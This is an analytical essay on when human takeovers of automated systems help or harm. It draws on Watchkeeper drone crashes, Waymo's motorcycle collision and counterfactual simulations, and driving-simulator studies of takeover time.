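1. At the Connect Point, the last waypoint before landing, the drone lowers its flaps, switches on two laser altimeters and joins a three-degree descent path.
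2. Closer to the runway, the computer uses the laser readings to correct the height it gets from satellite navigation.
3. At 7 metres, it halves the angle of descent and lines the drone up with the runway.
4. When the altimeters read less than 1 metre, a "ground touch" window opens, and the computer starts checking for the motion of a touchdown.
5. If it registers a touchdown, it checks for a bounce. Once the drone has settled, it records the drone as on the ground.
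6. The tail surfaces push the nose down so that the nosewheel grips the runway, and the engine drops to idle.

Step 6 is harmless on a runway and disastrous in the air, so the drone's safety depends on getting steps 4 and 5 right.

When the main wheels hit the ground, the drone gets an upward jolt and its nose starts to drop. The software takes a measure of acceleration in metres per second squared and subtracts the pitch rate in degrees per second, which is negative when the nose is dropping. If the result stays above 7 for a tenth of a second, the software registers a touchdown. For example, an acceleration measure of 2 with the nose dropping at 6 degrees per second gives 8, but so does a measure of −4 with the nose dropping at 12 degrees per second, so a sharp enough dive can register as a touchdown without any jolt. The height window is supposed to prevent this in flight.

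The computer also aborts the landing if the drone hasn't reached the rolling stage 2.8 seconds after the altimeters first give a low reading. Any abort resets the record to "in air", so a false touchdown doesn't carry over to the next approach.

### What master override switches off

The Defence Safety Authority lists 20 conditions that make the computer abort a landing. The crew can override 12 of them individually. A setting called master override switches off all 20 and leaves only the crew's own abort command. The eight that the crew can't override individually include the 2.8-second limit, the condition most directly suited to catching a false touchdown.

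Master override can also change how the computer detects a touchdown. If the altimeters fail or disagree near the runway, the computer stops using them and opens the touchdown detection window at a height of 20 metres instead of 1, to allow for errors in the satellite height. At the usual approach speed of about 55 knots, the window opens roughly 17 seconds early, and a gust in that time can produce the same readings as a touchdown. A crew that understood "override" to mean "ignore the faults and keep landing" would have no reason to expect this change.

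Thales recommended master override for situations in which going around might put lives at greater risk.

### WK031: landing ahead of a thunderstorm

On 16 October 2014, civilian contractors were flying Watchkeeper WK031 on a training flight from West Wales Airport, near Aberporth. Thunderstorms were forecast, so they decided to land after 90 minutes. According to FlightGlobal, they doubted the laser altimeters would work properly over a wet runway and knew a height discrepancy would trigger an abort. They first selected the individual override for altimeter differences, then the master override. BBC News' *Aberporth airfield crash drone scrapped, says MoD report* adds that they feared the drone would fly into a thunderstorm, and that two of the crew were experienced former RAF pilots.

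The touchdown window opened at 20 metres, and turbulence led the computer to register a touchdown. Witnesses saw the nose drop suddenly when the drone was still 10 to 15 feet up. The ground station's display showed that the drone had landed, and the crew learned of the crash only from a call on the tower's radio frequency. They then tried to cut the engine, without effect.

The software specification that the Defence Safety Authority quotes allows the window to open at 20 metres only when master override is on. With only the individual override on, the computer would probably have ignored the turbulence until the drone was within a metre of the runway. But the other abort conditions would have stayed active, and any of them could have sent the drone back up towards the storm.

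The crew's choice was therefore reasonable given the danger they knew about. Master override made possible the software error that caused the crash. FlightGlobal does not indicate that the crew knew the setting could raise the height at which the computer started checking for touchdown. If they didn't, they could not have weighed that risk against the storm.

### WK006: two aborts and a third attempt

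A year later, on 2 November 2015, an Army crew lost another Watchkeeper, WK006, at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire after selecting the same setting. They had taken off in fog and expected to land through low cloud. As the drone passed the Connect Point on its first approach, the beams from its laser altimeters reflected off the cloud just below. The altimeters read less than a metre when the drone was more than 300 feet up, so the touchdown window opened. After 2.8 seconds, the computer aborted the landing. The second approach ended the same way, except that the computer also registered a false touchdown before aborting.

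The crew saw the caution "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT", which didn't mention the altimeters. Following their reference cards, they had already switched off a ground-proximity check that was prone to false alarms in cloud but would also have reacted to the false heights. After talking to the authorising officer, a contractor with 435 hours on the Watchkeeper, they selected master override to make sure the drone would land.

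The flight data show what the setting suppressed on the third approach:

| Time | Height | Event | Automatic abort suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:49:46.0 | 362 ft | The altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 metres, and the touchdown window opens | Ground proximity (already off) |
| 15:49:47.2 | | The drone noses down to join the descent path, and the computer registers a touchdown and then a bounce | |
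| 15:49:48.8 | | The 2.8-second limit expires | Touchdown timeout |
| 15:49:49.5 | 325 ft | The computer records the drone as on the ground | |
| 15:50:25.5 | 136 ft | The altimeters disagree, and the computer stops using them | Altimeter difference |
| 15:50:46.3 | 23 ft | The computer skips the last part of the descent and begins its post-landing actions | |
| 15:50:48.0 | 0 ft | The drone hits the runway 35 degrees nose down | |

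For 57 seconds, the computer listed the drone as on the ground while guiding it down a normal approach. The crew could still have saved it by aborting the landing, because master override leaves their own abort command working and an abort would have reset the record. But they had no obvious reason to abort. Although the displays showed the bounce and the timeout, the crew had just selected a setting meant to get past that timeout. Once the tail surfaces moved, they had about a second and a half to react.

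So WK006 needed more human intervention during the approach, even though an earlier intervention had put it in danger.

The crew's decision is harder to defend than the one on WK031, because the drone had hours of fuel left and no storm was approaching. No other aircraft were due to use the airfield, and the Defence Safety Authority thought the crew would probably have got a longer landing slot if they had asked for one because of a technical problem. But sunset was an hour away when they selected the override, and neither they nor the ground team were used to recovering the drone in the dark. The captain also felt under pressure to land. Recordings show that the crew didn't discuss waiting for a gap in the cloud, and they didn't ask the Met Office whether one was likely.

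They also lacked information that other people had. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) reports that since 2013 Thales had restricted flights at West Wales Airport when there was cloud at the Connect Point, but hadn't told the Army's operators at Boscombe Down. Thales also described the Watchkeeper in its user documents as an all-weather aircraft, which Air Marshal Dick Garwood, then head of the Defence Safety Authority, said was untrue. In March 2015 Thales gave a presentation on the use of master override in the WK031 crash, but the Ministry of Defence didn't publish the report on that crash until August 2016, nine months after WK006 was lost.

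The Defence Safety Authority named three causal factors: the use of laser heights at the Connect Point, the cloud there, and flawed software logic. It called the decision to fly in the forecast weather a contributory factor. I think this puts the blame in roughly the right place, because a crew should be able to tell a landing computer to keep going without also allowing it to lower the nose at 23 feet.

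### WK050: an engine cut during a go-around

The third crash involved the opposite sensing error. On 13 June 2018, WK050 landed at West Wales Airport beyond its planned touchdown point, and the computer failed to register the landing. According to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals*, the computer aborted the landing near the end of the runway, and the drone powered up and climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres. The drone glided over a road and hit a tree near a school, 900 metres beyond its intended landing point. Nobody was hurt, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135* (2018), a user-edited record.

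Forces News quotes the Ministry of Defence's report as finding that the drone "would have completed its automatic go-around" and could then have made another approach. The article says this would have happened if the crew had "taken control", which makes little sense because the computer was already flying the go-around. The report presumably meant that the go-around would have succeeded if the pilot had left the engine running.

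That conclusion is plausible, because the automatic go-around was a routine manoeuvre and WK006 had flown two in fog without difficulty. But the article doesn't say whether the investigators tested their conclusion in a simulation, as Waymo did for its 2018 motorcycle collision.

The article also doesn't explain why the pilot cut the engine or what the Army had trained pilots to do after a long landing.

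The pilot may have thought that the drone was still on the ground and about to run off the runway. A Watchkeeper has no wheel brakes and relies on a hook catching a cable across the runway, so one that lands too far along may have nothing to stop it. If its engine then speeds up, cutting the power is a sensible way to limit the damage. If so, this was mode confusion, because the pilot's input suited a state the drone was no longer in. The pilot would have had only seconds to recognise from a ground station that the drone was airborne again.

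Alternatively, the pilot may have known that the drone was climbing but distrusted the computer. That distrust would have had some basis, because the computer had just missed a landing and similar software had already wrecked two Watchkeepers by registering landings that hadn't happened. But cutting the engine at 12 metres made a crash almost certain. If the pilot thought the go-around had a one-in-five chance of failing, cutting the engine made sense only if a failed go-around would have done more than five times as much harm as that crash. A drone flying out of control could have hurt someone, but so could one gliding across a road without power.

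An earlier mistake on WK006 shows why height mattered. After the first automatic abort, the crew sent the landing command again, hoping the drone would rejoin the approach, but it turned away towards the start of the landing route. They ordered an abort six seconds later, and it turned back. That crew had also interrupted an automatic go-around without correctly predicting the result, but they had enough height and engine power to undo the mistake.

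### Cutting short a manoeuvre and disabling a protection

The Aviation Safety Network entry describes the WK050 accident as a loss of control after a "manual override". The same term could describe what the crews of WK031 and WK006 did, although the actions were very different.

The pilot of WK050 cut the engine during a manoeuvre, immediately removing the power the drone needed to finish its climb. To judge that decision, an investigator mainly has to ask whether the manoeuvre would have worked. If the Ministry of Defence was right that it would have, the intervention was unnecessary in the sense used here, whatever the pilot believed. That label describes the outcome and doesn't establish negligence, because a pilot who thought the drone was still on the runway might have done exactly what the training required.

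Disabling a protection has no effect unless something else goes wrong. The crew of WK006 selected master override four minutes before the drone began its final approach. If the altimeters had worked, the drone might have landed normally, and the crew would have had one more reason to trust the setting. Judging by the flight data, the crash wasn't inevitable even with false altimeter readings. On the first approach, the touchdown window opened but the computer didn't register a touchdown. It registered one on each of the next two approaches because the drone pitched down sharply to join the descent path.

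It's also harder to decide whether disabling a protection was unnecessary. Without master override, WK006 would almost certainly have aborted a third time if the cloud was still there. That would have kept the drone safe for the moment, but the computer couldn't have landed it until the cloud cleared. The override was unnecessary only because the crew could probably have waited. For WK031, waiting meant keeping the drone in the air with a thunderstorm approaching, and nobody can say with confidence that it would have survived. I would therefore call the override on WK006 avoidable and leave the one on WK031 undecided.

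This distinction also affects how accidents appear in the records. An engine cut shortly before a crash looks like a human cause, but an override that the crew selected minutes earlier can be overlooked in favor of the software fault it exposed, because the computer was flying when the drone hit the ground. A count of accidents within a few seconds after a takeover would include WK050 but miss the other two.

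The Army's other two losses of the period, WK042 and WK043, also suggest that intervention was not the main problem. They crashed on 3 February and 24 March 2017 after taking off from West Wales Airport. Janes reports that investigators found shortcomings in the flight-control system and in the drone's ability to operate in cold weather. Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* attributes the March crash to a computer failure and says inadequate training contributed. Neither article describes a mistaken takeover.

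Human intervention contributed to three of the five losses, but the automation also made an error in each of them. The crews of WK031 and WK006 disabled checks that could have caught a false touchdown detection. The pilot of WK050 stopped the computer from recovering after it failed to detect a touchdown. Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, blamed Thales and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works", according to Janes. He also criticised them for making the drone too complex for its crews.

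## The Waymo motorcycle collision and the test of what the software would have done

Four months after a pilot cut the engine of Watchkeeper WK050, a test driver in California took over from a self-driving car and collided with a motorcycle. Waymo, the Alphabet company testing the car, simulated the same situation without the takeover and announced that its software would have avoided the crash.

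### The collision on El Camino Real

Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle*, filed with California's DMV, gives the basic facts. At 7:16 a.m. on 19 October 2018, a clear, dry morning, a Chrysler Pacifica minivan was driving itself along El Camino Real in Mountain View at about 21 mph, in the middle of three lanes. A box truck was blocking two lanes, and a car on the left began to move into the minivan's lane to avoid it. The test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and started to move into the right lane.

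A motorcycle travelling at about 28 mph had just entered that lane from behind the minivan to overtake it on the right. The motorcycle and the minivan's right rear corner collided. The rider reported injuries and went to hospital, and the minivan's bumper had minor damage.

Waymo ticked "conventional mode" on the form because the driver had already switched the automation off. The takeover appears only in the written account, so anyone who sorted collisions by that box alone would count this one as manual driving.

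In Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving*, John Krafcik, then the company's chief executive, wrote that the driver was concentrating on the car to his left and didn't see the motorcyclist pull out from behind him. A mirror check a few seconds earlier might have shown an empty right lane. The Waymo car's sensors cover all directions at once, and according to Krafcik the software was tracking both the other car and the motorcycle and had correctly predicted what each would do. In the simulation, the Waymo car slowed down, moved slightly within its lane, and hit neither of them.

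Waymo ran this simulation itself, using its own software and recordings, and had an interest in the result. Government Technology reports that the collision came days before Waymo became the first company with California's permission to test cars without a driver on public roads. The claim may still be true, but readers can't check it because Krafcik's post gives no distances or timings and doesn't explain how the simulation represented the other two road users.

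### From a recorded scene to a verdict

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, which covers test driving near Phoenix in 2019, describes the company's method of counterfactual simulation in much more detail, but Waymo may have done some things differently in 2018.

Engineers start the simulation with the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement, along with what its sensors recorded. The simulation takes everything before that point as given. If the software had already driven into a bad position, the simulation can show only how well it would have got out of it. On El Camino Real, a more cautious system might have slowed down for the blocked lanes before the driver felt the need to intervene.

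The sensor recordings also show the scene only from the path the car took. Waymo (2026) acknowledges that scenes reconstructed only from recordings break down visually when the simulated route departs too far from the original. Its newer simulator generates the missing camera and laser images, which may be realistic but can't show what was really behind a parked van. This problem should have been small in the motorcycle case because the simulated minivan stayed in its lane.

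Next, the engineers run the driving software in simulation as if nobody had taken over. For the Phoenix study, Waymo used the version in the car at the time, because engineers had used the same disengagements to improve later versions. The result still depends on the simulated car braking and steering like the real one. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company checks such assumptions on closed test tracks.

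The behaviour of other road users is harder to reproduce. At first, the simulation moves them along the paths they took in reality and checks whether the simulated car overlaps with any of them. If it does, Waymo replaces the recorded path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve to avoid a collision. For example, a test driver might override the software when it begins to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. The car behind never had to brake in reality, so in a simple replay it drives through the slowing test car, although a real driver would probably have slowed down too.

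Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *ReactSim-Bench* how badly a simple replay can fail. They built 2,636 scenarios in which an automated car departs from its recorded path while the surrounding traffic follows the recording. The car collided with another vehicle in 83% of them. They deliberately chose situations in which the other vehicles would need to react, so this isn't a typical error rate, but takeovers often happen in such situations.

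If the simulation lets other road users react, they may no longer do whatever led to the disengagement. *DRARL* (2025), which uses recorded disengagements to train driving software, points out this problem. A simulated driver on El Camino Real might stay behind the truck, and the software would then pass without being tested on the original situation.

Waymo's two-stage check can also miss collisions. Suppose another driver brakes because the test driver has swerved. In the replay, the other driver still brakes, although the simulated car never swerves. If that braking prevents a collision in the replay, the computer finds no contact and does not go on to model the other driver's behaviour.

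The last step is to decide whether the software would have avoided a collision, which can depend on a small assumption, such as how quickly the driver behind reacts. Suppose the simulated car brakes to a stop from 21 mph (9.4 metres per second), with another car 12 metres behind at the same speed. If both brake equally hard, the driver behind needs a gap of 9.4 metres for each second he takes to react. He stops with 2.6 metres to spare if he reacts in one second, but if he takes 1.5 seconds he needs 14.1 metres and hits the car in front.

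Waymo's published results use models that produce a single response to each situation, so this event would count as either a collision or no collision. A probability of collision would describe it better. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* suggests this as a possible improvement and calls its simulations informative but not definitive.

Nobody can test the verdict against reality, because a real drive has only one outcome. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) instead runs the same artificial world twice in the CARLA simulator, changing only the automated car's movements. This gives a correct answer to compare predictions with, but it is correct only for CARLA's traffic.

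### Did the takeover cause the motorcycle collision?

Of the two parts of Waymo's claim, the one about the motorcycle barely needs a simulation, because the rider was overtaking in the right lane and a minivan that stayed in the middle lane would almost certainly not have hit him or her. The main doubt is about the nudge, because Krafcik doesn't say which way the simulated minivan moved. Moving away from the merging car would have taken it to the right, leaving the motorcycle less room.

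The claim that the software would also have avoided the car on the left depends much more on assumptions. After the takeover, that car's driver was moving into a lane that the minivan was leaving. If the minivan had stayed in its lane, the driver might have backed off or kept coming. The form also leaves out which two lanes the truck was blocking. If one of them was the middle lane, the minivan would soon have had to stop or move right anyway.

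In its disengagement report, Waymo (2016) said its simulator could create thousands of variations on an event, with road users moving at different times, speeds and angles. But Krafcik gives one outcome in his post and doesn't say how often the software avoided both vehicles when the timing changed.

Waymo's own data also give reason to doubt that software will always avoid a vehicle it is tracking. In four of the Phoenix events, a car tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn with its indicator on. The test driver took over each time, and there was no collision. In the simulations, the software made the turn and the Waymo car hit the passing car. The passing drivers were arguably at fault, and the software was turning rather than keeping its lane, but in these cases the test drivers handled a vehicle coming up on the right better than the software did.

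The driver's takeover on El Camino Real was probably unnecessary and probably caused the collision. The collision is weaker evidence that he should have left the software in control, because he could have taken over and braked in his lane, which is roughly what Waymo says the software would have done. The harm came from moving sideways into a lane he hadn't properly checked.

### Collisions that test drivers prevented

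Waymo's simulations also produced evidence in favour of its drivers. Google, which ran the project before Waymo became a separate company, reported 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles of testing in California in 2014 and 2015. According to the company's account, quoted by Robohub, the software detected a fault and handed over control in 272 of them. The driver stepped in for safety reasons in the other 69.

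Google replayed the drivers' 69 interventions in its simulator and found that without them, the car would have made contact with something in 13 cases, or about one in five. If the simulations were right, the other 56 interventions weren't needed to prevent contact. But a driver has to decide before knowing whether an intervention is needed, and an unnecessary one is usually harmless.

The 13 contacts amount to about one every 33,000 miles. Robohub reported that the rate had fallen to about one every 74,000 miles by the end of the period, and that a few of the contacts weren't the system's fault. These figures exclude any contacts that would have happened in the 272 fault cases if nobody had been there to take the wheel.

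The following year's report from Waymo lists 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles and describes the same replay method, but its main text doesn't give the number of simulated contacts. It says Waymo told its drivers to take control whenever they had any doubt about safety, and also to make the ride more comfortable or help traffic flow, which explains why so many takeovers would look unnecessary afterwards. Waymo also had many thousands of routine disengagements a year that it didn't have to report.

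The Phoenix study gives the fullest count. In 6.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts, and simulation predicted another 27 if drivers had not taken over. In two of the actual contacts, the driver had taken over and still collided, but simulation predicted a moderately worse impact without the takeover. Waymo classified those two by their simulated outcomes, so its headline figures are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

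| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly at junctions and driveways | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist walking or riding into the car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Almost all the rear-end collisions actually happened, while almost all the angled ones occurred only in simulation. As in California's records, test drivers could do little about a car approaching from behind. In all 14 actual rear-end collisions, another vehicle ran into the Waymo car.

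The simulated contacts also include the most severe event in the study, in which an oncoming car turned left across the Waymo car's path. Airbags would have gone off in five of the 29 simulated contacts and went off in three of the 18 actual ones.

Some of the collisions counted as prevented depend on assumptions about what other people would have done. In the head-on case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. If the other driver would have swerved, the test driver did not prevent a collision.

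### A table that crash records leave half empty

The Phoenix figures can fill part of a table that also covers takeovers that ended safely and driving without a takeover. The table leaves out one collision in a car that had no test driver.

| | Collision or other contact | No contact |
|---|---|---|
| Driver took over | At least 2, both predicted to be worse without the takeover | Probably more than 27,000 disengagements, including 27 in which simulation predicted contact |
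| Driver did not take over | At most 17 | The rest of the 6.1 million miles, including an unknown number of dangerous moments |

The figure of 27,000 is inferred from Waymo's report that more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. If that share applies to Phoenix, the 27 contacts are less than 0.1% of the disengagements there, so the total is more than 27,000.

Crash records include only cases in which a crash happened, so they leave out the 27 prevented collisions. The takeovers that prevented those collisions look the same as thousands of others made for comfort or convenience. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) found that an immediate collision followed 68% of the disengagements in a set of California collision reports, but those reports couldn't include any takeover that had prevented a crash.

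Waymo's figures strongly support the test drivers. By those figures, the supervised cars would have had about 46 contacts instead of 19 without any takeovers. Even if takeovers had caused all 17 contacts that the table lists under "did not take over", which is very unlikely given how many were rear-end collisions, takeovers would still have prevented more contacts than they caused.

That comparison could be wrong if the study left out some collisions after a takeover. It covers contacts that happened while a car was in self-driving mode. Waymo called the motorcycle crash "a manual collision", and it isn't clear that the study would have counted a similar crash in Phoenix. In the two collisions after a takeover that the study does mention, the driver's action helped. But the result would reverse only if Waymo had left out at least ten contacts caused by takeovers, even on the extreme assumption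 that takeovers also caused the 17.

The estimate of 27 could also be too low. If each of the 27,000 disengagements that Waymo cleared had carried a one in 1,000 chance of contact, drivers would have prevented another 27 collisions. Most of those disengagements were routine, so the chance was probably much smaller, but with so many disengagements, even a tiny chance could raise the estimate noticeably.

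Waymo's interests also make the overall finding more believable. A company that wants to show its software is safe has little reason to exaggerate how often its test drivers prevented accidents. The same interests make its conclusion about the motorcycle collision less convincing, because Waymo found that the software would have done better than the driver.

The result applies to trained professionals. Waymo chose drivers with good records, taught them defensive driving, monitored them for drowsiness and gave them no task except watching the road and the car. It expected them to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers. Someone using driver assistance on the way home from work may do much worse.

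The balance can also shift as software improves. Google's rate in 2015 was one prevented contact every 74,000 miles, compared with one every 226,000 miles in Phoenix, although the roads and methods were different. If drivers keep making bad takeovers at the same rate while the software leaves fewer collisions for them to prevent, the bad takeovers will eventually outnumber the useful ones.

### Outside checks

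No outside group appears to have repeated Waymo's simulation of the motorcycle collision or of the Phoenix events. A more recent crash shows what a check might involve, although Waymo simulated a human driver in that case. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to its model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph.

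The model had been peer-reviewed this time, but its starting point was still open to dispute. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and avoided the panic stop. Waymo's comparison started the hypothetical human driver at the same speed and position as its car, so it couldn't test that objection. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wanted Waymo to release the video to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

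Federal investigators have video from the car and from a camera at the school. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it released these preliminary facts in March 2026.

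## Experiments on how fast and how well people take over

Unlike Waymo's test drivers, the participants in most takeover experiments are ordinary drivers. Researchers put them in a simulator, often with something to distract them, and stage the same event for each driver. This avoids the selection problem in California's collision records. If drivers given five seconds' warning do worse than similar drivers given seven, the shorter warning is the likely reason, because both groups faced the same danger.

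Experimenters nearly always choose an event that the automation can't handle, so somebody has to take over. Their results show how quickly and smoothly people do this, but rarely whether people also take over when they shouldn't.

### Four moments in a takeover

The term "takeover time" suggests a single moment at which the driver is back in control. Researchers actually measure several:

- **First touch:** a hand reaches the wheel or a foot reaches a pedal.
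- **First deliberate input:** the driver steers or brakes firmly enough to change what the car is doing. Takeover time normally ends here.
- **Regained awareness:** the driver knows what is around the car and what is about to happen.
- **Stable control:** the driver's steering has settled.

Drivers don't always reach these moments in that order. A driver can swerve around an obstacle before finding out whether the next lane is free, as the Waymo test driver did on El Camino Real. Awareness is the hardest to measure because researchers can't observe it directly. They usually record where the driver looks as a rough substitute.

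### Five or seven seconds of warning

Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Take over!* (2013), tested 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator. The automation drove along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h, and the experimenters told participants that it was flawless and needed no monitoring. Participants did a visual search task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved, revealing a crash that blocked the lane, and a tone and an icon signalled participants to take over. At that point, half of them were five seconds from the crash and half were seven seconds away.

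Another 17 employees drove the same route by hand and got no warning sound. Forty-one people remained after the researchers excluded some participants, including four in the automated group who had noticed the crash on their own.

| | Automated, 5 s | Automated, 7 s | By hand, 5 s | By hand, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Average time to first deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s | | |
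| Average time to first deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s | | |
| Average peak acceleration | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The peak acceleration combines braking and sideways movement, and indicates how close the tyres came to losing grip. It was two to three times as high for drivers taking over from automation as for those who had been driving all along.

Drivers given two more seconds of warning started braking about a second later, so only about half of the extra time was left for the manoeuvre. In the five-second group, the rush led three drivers to stop completely or swerve onto the hard shoulder, although Gold and colleagues had kept the middle lane empty. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, and Gold and colleagues conclude that a car in the blind spot could have led to collisions in both groups.

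These results fit Bainbridge's prediction that control is roughest just after a takeover. Lack of time can't fully explain the roughness, because drivers who took over from automation with seven seconds' warning had more time left for their manoeuvre than manual drivers with five, yet drove more roughly. But the manual drivers had been watching the road while the others had been looking at a screen, so the experiment can't separate the effect of automation from that of distraction. Drivers who had only been watching the automation might have done much better.

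The evidence that a longer warning makes the takeover smoother is also weaker than it looks, because the difference in peak acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant. This is unsurprising with groups of only 15 and 13 drivers.

### What makes people faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ended when the participant first braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of the 520 average takeover times was 2.72 seconds.

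They then compared conditions within the same experiments, which gives better evidence of cause than comparing different experiments.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone or tablet | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed before the takeover* | 1.19 s slower |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
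| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| The second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | 1.41 s faster |

*Based on five or fewer experiments.

Age made no consistent difference, although older people tend to have slower reactions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't need to.

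Drivers take longer to take over when they have a larger time budget, which shows that takeover time is partly a choice. Eriksson and Stanton reviewed 25 studies and, as Zhang and colleagues summarise, found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds for a three-second budget and 3.04 seconds for a seven-second one. Four more seconds of warning therefore left drivers only about two more seconds to act after taking over. People with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat first, as a designer would want.

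Eriksson and Stanton also tested takeovers in non-critical situations, without time pressure. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), 26 people aged 20 to 52 travelled at 70 mph in a simulator, with and without another task to do, and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when asked. The slowest driver might have reacted much sooner with an obstacle ahead. But a car that requests a takeover because its motorway section is ending also has to allow for a driver who takes 25 seconds, and an average takeover time doesn't show how slow the slowest drivers are.

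Slow responses matter most for accidents, and the pooled averages probably understate them. Participants who never responded had no takeover time, so the averages leave them out. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people took part in several conditions, and people are about a second faster the second time. A private owner, by contrast, might get the first urgent request after months of uneventful driving. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

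People respond fastest when the danger is most urgent, but they often brake or steer too hard in those cases, so a short takeover time doesn't necessarily mean that someone took over well.

### How much time a driver needs to stop

Suppose a car approaches a fixed obstacle at speed *v*. During the takeover time *t*, it covers a distance of *vt*. Once the driver brakes with deceleration *a*, it needs another *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. Dividing the total distance by the initial speed gives the smallest time budget that avoids a collision:

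minimum time budget = *t* + *v*/(2*a*)

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with hard braking of 8 m/s² and a takeover time of 2.5 seconds, the budget is 2.5 + 30/16, or about 4.4 seconds. This is the time the car would take to reach the obstacle at constant speed. The car covers 75 metres before the driver brakes and 56 metres afterwards. The whole stop takes 6.25 seconds because the car slows down.

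| Takeover time | Minimum time budget | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 2.9 s | 86 m |
| 2.5 s | 4.4 s | 131 m |
| 4.0 s | 5.9 s | 176 m |
| 8.0 s | 9.9 s | 296 m |
| 25.7 s | 27.6 s | 827 m |

At 30 metres per second, each extra second of takeover time adds a second to the time budget, and the car has to detect the obstacle 30 metres further away. The 10-second budget in rules for Level 3 cars leaves about 8 seconds for the takeover itself at this speed.

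Small delays can lead to high impact speeds. If the car requests a takeover 4.4 seconds before the obstacle and the driver takes 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5, the car is 30 metres short of the distance it needs to stop. The square of the impact speed is twice the deceleration times the missing distance, here 2 × 8 × 30, or 480, so the car hits the obstacle at about 22 metres per second (79 km/h). A driver who is half a second late still hits it at about 56 km/h. A crash record would show that both drivers took over and then crashed, although the crashes would have been worse if they had not taken over.

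The formula gives a minimum because it assumes the driver brakes at full force immediately. On a slippery road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the 2.5-second takeover needs a time budget of 6.25 seconds. Steering around the obstacle can take less distance, but only if the driver knows the next lane is free.

In Gold and colleagues' experiment, a driver at 120 km/h who began full braking after 2.06 seconds, the average for the five-second group, would have needed a time budget of 4.1 seconds to stop. Five seconds was therefore enough for an average driver to stop but left less than a second to look around, which may be why so few in that group checked the blind spot.

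### How long steering takes to settle

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, measured what happens after a driver regains control. Participants travelled at 70 mph along a gently curving motorway in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. The automation switched off every six minutes on one drive, and on another whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for at least 10 seconds. Each time, the participant drove by hand for about a minute with no obstacle in the way.

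The researchers recorded the driver's gaze, small steering corrections and how much the car wandered within its lane. For the first 10 seconds, drivers made few corrections. Corrections and wandering then rose sharply and didn't level off until 35 to 40 seconds after the handover. So even with no emergency, drivers reached stable control long after most experiments would have stopped measuring.

Drivers' gaze after a handover also depended on why the automation had switched off. They looked steadily at the road after the regular six-minute handovers, but their gaze remained unsettled for up to 40 seconds if the system had switched off because they were looking away. Merat and colleagues conclude that people regain control better when they expect the handover, although the difference in how much the car wandered was not statistically significant.

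People can steer within the first 10 seconds if they have to. Gold's participants steered around a crash in two or three seconds. On an empty road, with the car already in the middle of its lane, drivers had little to correct.

The 40-second figure also has no manual comparison. All three drives in the experiment used automation, so it isn't clear how steady the same people would have been without it. The sample size is slightly uncertain too, because the article reports 46 participants and missing data from 12, which would leave 34, but analyses 37. Still, the delay suggests a risk that takeover times don't measure. A driver who has responded to a request in two seconds may handle a second hazard 15 seconds later worse than usual.

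### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

The drivers in these experiments either received a request to take over or found that the automation had switched off. But a Level 2 system may give no signal at all when it fails to recognise something on the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested how people respond to this in real cars on a test track. Of the 76 drivers in two of its experiments, 21 (28%) hit a stationary obstacle while looking at it.

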